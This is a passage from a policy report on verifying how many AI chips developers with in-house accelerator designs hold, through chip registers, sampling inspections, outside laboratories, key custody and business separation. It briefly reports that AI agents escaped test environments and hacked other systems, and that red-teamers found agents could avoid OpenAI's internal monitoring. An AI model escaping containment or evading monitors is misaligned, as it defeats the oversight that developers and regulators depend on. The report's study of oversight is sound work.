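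Power use also gives an outsider a fair idea of computing capacity, even if the chips are an unfamiliar in-house design. Suppose a site draws 100 megawatts and half of this reaches the accelerators, with the rest going to cooling, networking and other equipment. At 700 watts each, it could run about 71,000 Jalapeño chips. With Nvidia's Rubin, at 900 to 1,150 watts per compute die, it could run between 43,000 and 56,000 dies. An outsider who guessed the wrong chip could therefore be wrong about the number by more than 60%.

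But a Rubin die is faster than a Jalapeño chip. At their published 4-bit speeds, the site full of Jalapeño chips would perform about 9.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, and the site full of Rubins between 7.6 and 9.7 × 10<sup>20</sup>. The possible error shrinks to less than 30% because chips of the same generation do similar amounts of work per watt. The method is much less accurate if the building might contain older chips.

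Heat images can show whether equipment is running. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American advocacy group, counted 35 gas turbines in aerial photographs of xAI's data centre in Memphis. The company had applied for permits for 15, and the city's mayor said that only 15 were switched on. The group then published heat images in which at least 33 of the turbines were hot. The images were good evidence about the site's power supply, but they did not show whether xAI was training a Grok model there, or which one.

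Satellite images have the same limitation, and they give only a rough estimate of even the number of chips, as Epoch AI's overestimate for Trainium2 showed. The site's power meter may not reveal a training run either, so an inspector who needs to know what a data centre is used for will probably have to go inside or question the developer.

### Checks on the model and the company

Some regulators can question the developer directly, without finding out where its chips came from. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both had disclosed that AI agents had escaped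 from test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission has the same powers over both companies, although OpenAI has designed a chip and Anthropic is only beginning to design one.

The Commission's powers may not cover models that a developer hasn't released. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption applies to internal tests of such models. If they are right, a developer could do a great deal of computing before the Commission had any right to examine the result.

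The US government's access is less formal. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government has created one in practice. Also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and didn't let them return until 1 July.

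A test can show that a model is able to break into a computer network, but not how many copies the developer could run at once or whether the developer has started to train a stronger model. A government worried about either still needs to know about the developer's computing power, so access to models makes up for only part of what the government loses when a chip vendor's records disappear.

Outside evaluators can sometimes learn more about a company than a regulator does. In 2026, two researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which both study AI risks, spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that agents could avoid monitoring in several ways, and that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the tests began. A chip vendor couldn't have learned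 this from its invoices. But METR had no legal right to access and needed OpenAI's cooperation.

Employees know more than any of these outsiders, and a developer with its own chip team employs more people who know roughly how many chips it has. But they may not be willing to speak. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, one of them, Tomek Korbak, reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR. OpenAI said that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Even if OpenAI is right, other employees may now hesitate to contact outsiders, as the three researchers said they feared.

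### Developers that own factories

A developer could also avoid leaving records with an outside foundry by making its own chips. OpenAI considered building factories, but Reuters reported in October 2024 that the company had dropped the idea for the time being because of the cost and time required. Huawei appears to have gone further. The Financial Times reported in May 2025, based partly on satellite images, that Huawei was building an advanced chip production line in Shenzhen.

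Elon Musk's companies have the most ambitious American plan. SpaceX and Tesla are jointly investing $16.8 billion in Terafab, a chip factory in Grimes County, Texas, according to *Elon Musk's Vision* (Kachru, 2026). The state is contributing a $30 million grant. The factory is meant to make chips for Tesla's robots and for data centres that SpaceX wants to put into orbit. *Inside Terafab* (Yu, 2026) also names xAI as an intended user, so companies that Musk runs would own a model developer, a chip designer and a foundry.

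Construction of Terafab has begun, but the factory is years from replacing TSMC or Samsung. ABC News' *What to know about Elon Musk's massive $16.8 billion chip factory* (2026) reports Musk's claim that it will be the largest building in the world. Jin's *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab* (2026) reports that builders had poured concrete foundations by late September. A less reliable source, Alex's *Tesla and SpaceX Terafab* (2026), gives 2027 as the target for test chips and describes a possible $119 billion expansion. New chip factories are often late, and a leading-edge one usually costs more than the $16.8 billion committed so far.

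If Terafab succeeds, the American foundry rule may produce no information about it. BIS describes the foundries covered by the rule as manufacturers of chips "designed by another party", and Terafab would mostly make chips for its owners, so it may not be covered. Even if it were, Tesla is an approved designer, so a foundry would have no quarterly report to file on Tesla's chips. Accelerators sent from Grimes County to a data centre elsewhere in Texas are not exports.

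Terafab's suppliers would still have some records. ASML and other equipment makers would know which machines they had installed, and those machines limit how much the factory can produce. If it could process 10,000 wafers a month and got 50 good accelerators from each, it could make at most 6 million a year. The real number could be far lower, because many of the wafers would become chips for cars and robots. Unless Terafab also made its own high-bandwidth memory, SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron would know how much it bought from them.

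Tesla and SpaceX also have different shareholders, even though Musk runs both. Tesla's investors will want to know what it pays for its share of the factory and how many chips go to SpaceX. Listed American companies must disclose large dealings with businesses that their executives control, so the two companies' accounts should show some of their dealings with each other. A developer that owned such a factory outright would not have to account to a partner.

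## Ways to restore an independent check

A developer that designs its own chips still leaves records with a foundry, a packaging firm and usually a design partner. A government could collect those records and recover much of what a chip vendor's invoices would have shown. Other remedies bring in an outside tester, inspector or owner. These can reveal more, but they cost more, and some similar arrangements have failed in other industries.

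### Matching declarations to foundry records

Under direct reporting, a developer declares how many chips it has received, installed and retired, and the manufacturers separately declare how many they delivered. Suppose the two sides report these invented figures for a custom accelerator:

| Entry | Chips | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 100,000 | Packaging firm or design partner |
| In use | 92,000 | Developer |
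| Scrapped | 3,000 | Developer |
| Left to explain | 5,000 | – |

The 5,000 chips may be spares or awaiting installation, which can take months. But if each is about as fast as an H100 and achieves 40% of its peak, together they could perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in 58 days, so a yearly comparison would be too slow. The regulator would also have to check the 3,000 chips listed as scrapped, because some may still be running.

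The regulator should count chips after packaging. Suppose TSMC makes 125,000 dies and 80% work, which gives 100,000 chips. A regulator that saw only the die count and assumed 85% worked would expect 106,250 chips, and would look for 6,250 that never existed.

Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a worldwide register of this kind. Monitors would count chips at the factories, and at each later step the last known holder would be responsible for any missing chips. When a chip reached its final owner, the register would link its serial number to that owner. If an owner reported losing a large number of chips, the monitors could investigate. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also proposes that inspectors compare the register with factory logs, customs papers and cloud companies' purchases.

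A chip register has to include chips that are never sold to the company using them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would rely mainly on several years of sales records from chip manufacturers and distributors. For Google's TPUs, those records would have to include Broadcom's deliveries to Google. EU rules from 2014 on reporting wholesale energy trades had a similar gap, because companies generally did not have to report private contracts within their own corporate group unless the EU's energy agency asked.

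A register for domestic regulation also has to include chips that never leave the country, which the Chip Security Act would exclude. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, asked BIS to register any large collection of advanced chips within the United States. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported a related proposal by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist that companies notify BIS of the location and ownership of export-controlled chips.

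*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) predicts that running a register would cost little enough to justify a fairly low threshold for registration. It also warns that governments might press their own companies to falsify records, so a register is better evidence for a domestic regulator than for a rival state.

International trade in chemicals shows how often two honest declarations can disagree. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the exporting and importing countries both declare their trade in certain chemicals. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) reports that 581 of the 817 larger transfers declared for 2019, or 71%, didn't match. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW, 2017) found that the most common cause was differences in how countries had implemented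 the reporting rules. OPCW (2022) gives the example of a country that declares the weight of a whole mixture instead of the weight of the controlled chemical in it.

Chip companies could make similar mistakes if one counted dies and another counted boards with several chips on them. If 71% of chip deliveries didn't match, a regulator would be unlikely to notice a real diversion. A chip register should have far fewer mismatches, because chips have serial numbers and a national regulator can impose a single definition.

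Even a perfect register wouldn't show what the chips were computing. Baker and colleagues describe a further step in which a verifier estimates how many hours the chips were active and checks whether the developer's declared jobs account for that time, and how much of it. Scher and Thiergart warn that a developer could probably falsify a simple list of jobs, for instance by splitting one large training run into several smaller entries.

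### Inspecting a sample of chips

Inspectors can test a register without counting every chip. They pick serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. If 5% of the chips are not where the register puts them, a sample of 60 has a good chance of including at least one:

1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup> ≈ 95%

If 0.5% of chips are out of place, inspectors need to check a random sample of about 600 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The sample size barely depends on the size of the fleet, so a fleet of a million chips needs little more sampling than one of 100,000.

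Sampling works as well for a custom accelerator as for an Nvidia GPU. But the developer assigns the serial numbers of its own chips and could give two chips the same one. Inspectors could catch this by requesting signed replies from both chips at the same moment, provided each chip has its own secret key. To find chips that the developer had never registered, they would need a different method, such as counting the racks in a building and measuring its power use.

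*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates inspection as ready to use but labour-intensive. Nuclear inspections give a rough idea of the cost. The International Atomic Energy Agency spends roughly €150 million a year from its regular budget to check more than 1,300 facilities and other locations. There are far fewer large AI data centres, and one can cost billions of dollars.

Developers may object that inspectors would see how they connect their chips, which is a trade secret. Chemical companies had the same concern, and the Chemical Weapons Convention lets them cover equipment unrelated to the inspection. An AI developer could similarly cover its cabling while showing the chips' serial numbers. Covering the cabling wouldn't work if the inspectors also had to establish what the chips were doing.

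### Outside laboratories and outside keys

An outside laboratory could measure the peak speed of a custom accelerator, as the January 2026 export rule already requires for some chips bound for China. To test a chip like Jalapeño, the laboratory would need OpenAI's software, and OpenAI could supply a slow version. The laboratory should therefore also calculate the peak from the number of arithmetic units on the chip and how fast they run.

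Who pays the testing laboratory matters a great deal. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment made these changes together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

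A chip regulator could copy this by charging every designer a fee and assigning the laboratories itself, instead of letting the company choose.

An outside body could also hold some of the signing keys used to authenticate a chip's reports. Each chip's private key would stay inside the chip, but the outside body would sign the certificate confirming that the key belonged to a real accelerator. Chips could be designed to run new firmware only if both the developer and the outside body had signed it. The developer could then no longer certify a fake chip or secretly change how its chips counted operations.

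If the outside body issued one certificate for each finished chip, the regulator could compare the number of certificates with the packaging firm's count. A developer might still run a chip without a certificate, but the packaging firm's count would then be higher than the number of certificates.

An organization that holds keys is an attractive target for hackers. In 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that certified websites, and issued more than 500 false certificates. Someone used one to intercept Gmail traffic in Iran. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, which went bankrupt within weeks. Browser makers later began to require public logs of certificates so that outsiders could spot false ones. Chip certifiers could keep similar logs and limit access to regulators if the number of chips is confidential.

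Requiring two signatures also delays urgent security updates. The outside body could allow emergency updates and review them afterwards, but a developer might misuse that exception. More ambitious proposals would require several parties to approve each large training run. *Hardware-Level Governance* calls this speculative, because nobody has built a prototype or decided what should happen if one party doesn't respond.

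Shavit also recommends open-source roots of trust. Existing designs such as OpenTitan would keep the cost down, but an outside party would still need to hold the keys.

### When the manufacturer's own staff do the checking

A regulator without enough chip engineers could let the developer's employees certify chips on its behalf. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long done this with aircraft. It authorises manufacturers to choose employees who check designs for the agency while the manufacturers keep paying them.

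Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. In September 2020, an inquiry by the House transportation committee reported that Boeing had known since 2012 that a test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about the test but didn't tell the agency.

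The committee also obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the authorised employees who responded, 39% had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A Google engineer who certified a TPU's operation counter would face a similar conflict if an accurate count delayed Gemini. The Future of Life Institute's request to BIS includes a confidential channel for workers at AI companies, which might help.

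The FAA also lost track of what it had delegated. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, and key FAA staff didn't know. An international review in 2019 concluded that the agency hadn't understood the software well enough to assess it independently. A developer can change firmware far more often than Boeing changes an aircraft, so an AI regulator would need notice of every change that affects monitoring.

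American airlines had an excellent safety record under the same system of delegation that approved the 737 MAX, so the MAX doesn't prove that delegation always fails. Delegation also saves money. In March 2019, the FAA's acting head told senators that taking all the work back would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. An AI regulator has a much smaller task, so it should be able to do the most important checks itself. If it assigned 20 engineers to each of the seven American companies that design data-centre accelerators, it would need 140.

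If a regulator delegates checks to a company, it can at least protect the employees who do them. In December 2020, Congress gave the FAA the final say over which company employees act on the agency's behalf and let it fine companies that interfere with them. In 2024, an expert panel found that Boeing's reorganisation had made retaliation against these employees harder but still possible.

### Easier export terms for certified chips

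Governments can also reward companies for building in monitoring. Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposed doing this through an exception in the AI Diffusion Rule that let companies in many countries each receive the equivalent of 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Burga would have lowered the limit to 200 in countries where smuggling was more likely, but kept it at 1,700 for chips with a "High Security" certificate.

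To earn the certificate, a chip would need features that revealed its location or made it much less useful after diversion, and it would have to be expensive to tamper with. BIS could revoke the certificate if the features stopped working. Burga argues that requiring such features on every exported chip could force companies to install technology that wasn't ready, while a reward lets them decide when installing it is worth the cost.

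The AI Diffusion Rule no longer exists, so a new version would need different limits. The incentive would also be weak for a developer that uses its own chips. The old rule counted processing performance, and Jalapeño has more than three times the performance of an H100 by that measure. The two limits would have allowed about

3,200,000 ÷ 53,600 ≈ 60 chips without a certificate

26,900,000 ÷ 53,600 ≈ 500 chips with one

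A developer that wanted to install 50,000 of its own chips in Malaysia would be unlikely to redesign them just to ship 500 without a licence. A faster licence for certified chips, with no such cap, would be a stronger incentive. Neither would give the developer a reason to redesign chips that stay in the United States.

Burga notes that BIS lacks the money and staff to evaluate the features itself, and proposes requiring the chip companies to prove that the features work. This would reduce BIS's costs but leave it dependent on tests that the companies had run or paid for, much as Gujarat depended on auditors hired by the plants.

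### Separating the businesses

A government could also require an integrated company to separate its chip, cloud and model businesses. Accounting separation means each business keeps its own books and records what it supplies to the others. Functional separation adds separate managers, staff and computer systems, and usually a duty to treat outside customers the same as the company's own businesses. Full separation means selling a business to new owners.

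Aguirre suggests that separation, or "unbundling", might improve third-party reporting in AI, but leaves open whether the benefits would outweigh the costs. Belfield and Shin-Shin Hua point out that computing power suits such remedies better than the other inputs to AI, because chips and data centres are physical and countable. Employees can leave after a forced transfer, and sharing data can breach people's privacy.

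The best-known example of functional separation is in British telecoms. BT owned the local telephone network that its competitors needed to reach their customers. To avoid a full competition inquiry, it promised the regulator Ofcom in 2005 that it would run the network through a separate division, Openreach. From 2006, Openreach had to offer competitors the same products on the same terms as BT's own businesses. A board with a majority of independent members monitored compliance, and Ofcom could compare the service Openreach gave BT with the service it gave competitors.

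Competitors had connected their own equipment to about 200,000 of BT's local lines by the end of 2005 and to more than 5 million by the end of 2008. Some of that growth would have happened without Openreach, because Ofcom had also pushed BT to cut its prices. BT recorded a charge of about £70 million for creating Openreach in the first year, which was small for a company with annual sales of almost £20 billion.

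But Openreach still belonged to BT, so the conflict of interest remained. In 2017, Ofcom fined BT £42 million because Openreach had underpaid competitors the compensation it owed them for late installations in 2013 and 2014. The same year, BT agreed to make Openreach a legally separate company with its own board, but kept ownership of it. Ofcom had considered a complete break-up but decided it would cost more and be more disruptive.

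Evidence from electricity shows that full separation can raise or lower costs. New Zealand made its local network companies separate from electricity retailing and generation in 1998. *Ownership Unbundling in Electricity Distribution* (Nillesen and Pollitt, 2011) found that this did not increase competition as intended, but that the networks' costs fell and their service improved. In the United States, *Divestiture Policy and Operating Efficiency in U.S. Electric Power Distribution* (Kwoka, Pollitt and Sergici, 2010) found that local networks became less efficient when states forced their owners to sell power stations, but found no such loss when companies sold voluntarily.

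These studies measured costs and service, so they are little help in judging whether regulators learned more. EU electricity law is a more useful example on that question. Since 2009, it has let some energy groups keep their transmission networks if they meet strict conditions. The network company must have a compliance officer who reports to the national regulator, and it can't dismiss that officer without the regulator's approval. An integrated AI company could have a similar officer with access to its chip records. The officer would be informed and have some protection from management, and the arrangement would cost a tiny fraction of what a break-up would.

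At Google, functional separation would make DeepMind an ordinary customer of the TPU business, with orders and invoices like Anthropic's. The records would still come from companies with the same owner, so a regulator would have to check them against Broadcom's deliveries. Full separation would give the TPU business its own interests, but it would make designing chips and models together harder and might bring back a second profit margin.

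Separating chip design from OpenAI would create little independence, because a new company that owned Jalapeño would depend on OpenAI for nearly all its orders. If the regulator only wants a reliable count of chips, it could get one from Broadcom without a breakup. The case for separation is stronger where an integrated company also controls chips that its competitors need.

### Merger conditions and AI partnerships

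Competition authorities can demand some of these safeguards as a condition of approving a merger. In 2017, Broadcom bought Brocade, which made network switches. Broadcom also supplied chips to Cisco, Brocade's main competitor, and so had Cisco's confidential plans. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) allowed the purchase on condition that Broadcom keep the staff and systems handling Cisco's information separate from Brocade's business. A similar barrier could limit what Google's AI developers learn from Anthropic's use of TPUs.

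Such conditions protect customers' secrets, but they don't automatically give a regulator chip counts. An authority could add a reporting duty, but it would usually have to show that the duty addressed harm to competition. If a developer hires its own chip designers, there is no merger to attach conditions to. Partnerships may also fall outside merger law. In March 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that it couldn't review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it.

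American authorities have obtained more information than concessions. In January 2025, FTC staff published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had gained rights to consultation and some control, as well as access to sensitive technical and business information. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services. The FTC gathered this evidence under a legal power that lets it demand documents for a study without suspecting a violation. It could use the same power to ask integrated companies about their chips.

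In March 2025, the US Justice Department dropped a proposal in its Google search monopoly case to make Google sell its stake in Anthropic, and asked instead for advance notice of future AI investments. The department's 2026 inquiry into Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face could lead to conditions on Nvidia, but it concerns the distribution of models rather than chip records.

### The remedies compared

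The ratings of cost and risk in this table are rough judgments, since nobody has tried most of these remedies on AI companies.

| Remedy | What it restores for a developer's own chips | Cost | Privacy and secrecy | Security | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations matched to foundry records | An outside count of chips | Low | Reveals expansion plans to the regulator | A leaked register would show spies where chips are | A leak could help rivals or a dominant vendor |
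| Random inspection | Evidence that registered chips exist and are where they should be | Moderate | Inspectors may see trade secrets | More visitors to sensitive sites | Heavier burden on small developers |
| Outside laboratory | An independent figure for peak speed | Low to moderate | Reveals parts of the design | Low if the laboratory is secure | Fees and delays for new designers |
| Outside key custody | Signatures that the developer can't forge alone | Moderate | Low if the custodian sees no workloads | A stolen key could certify false reports | A custodian could delay some companies' updates |
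| Certification by the developer's staff | Expert review, with limited independence | Low for the regulator | Low | Staff may conceal weaknesses | Favours companies with large compliance teams |
| Easier export terms | A reason to build in monitoring | Low for government, higher for designers | Reveals chip locations | Buyers may defeat the features | Favours companies that already have them |
| Accounting or functional separation | Records of transfers between businesses | Moderate | Can protect outside customers' secrets | Low | Should help rivals that need the chips |
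| Full separation | A chip supplier with its own interests | Very high | Sends developers' plans to another company | Transfers of staff and systems create openings | Helps rivals, but may raise costs |
| Merger conditions | Whatever the authority negotiates | Moderate | Can protect customers' secrets | Low | Protects rivals if somebody enforces them |

A size threshold would spare small developers most of the reporting burden. If reporting began at 10,000 H100-equivalents, for example, OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 would have been 174 times the threshold. The rule would have to add up the chips of all companies under common control, or a developer could stay below the threshold by dividing its chips among subsidiaries.
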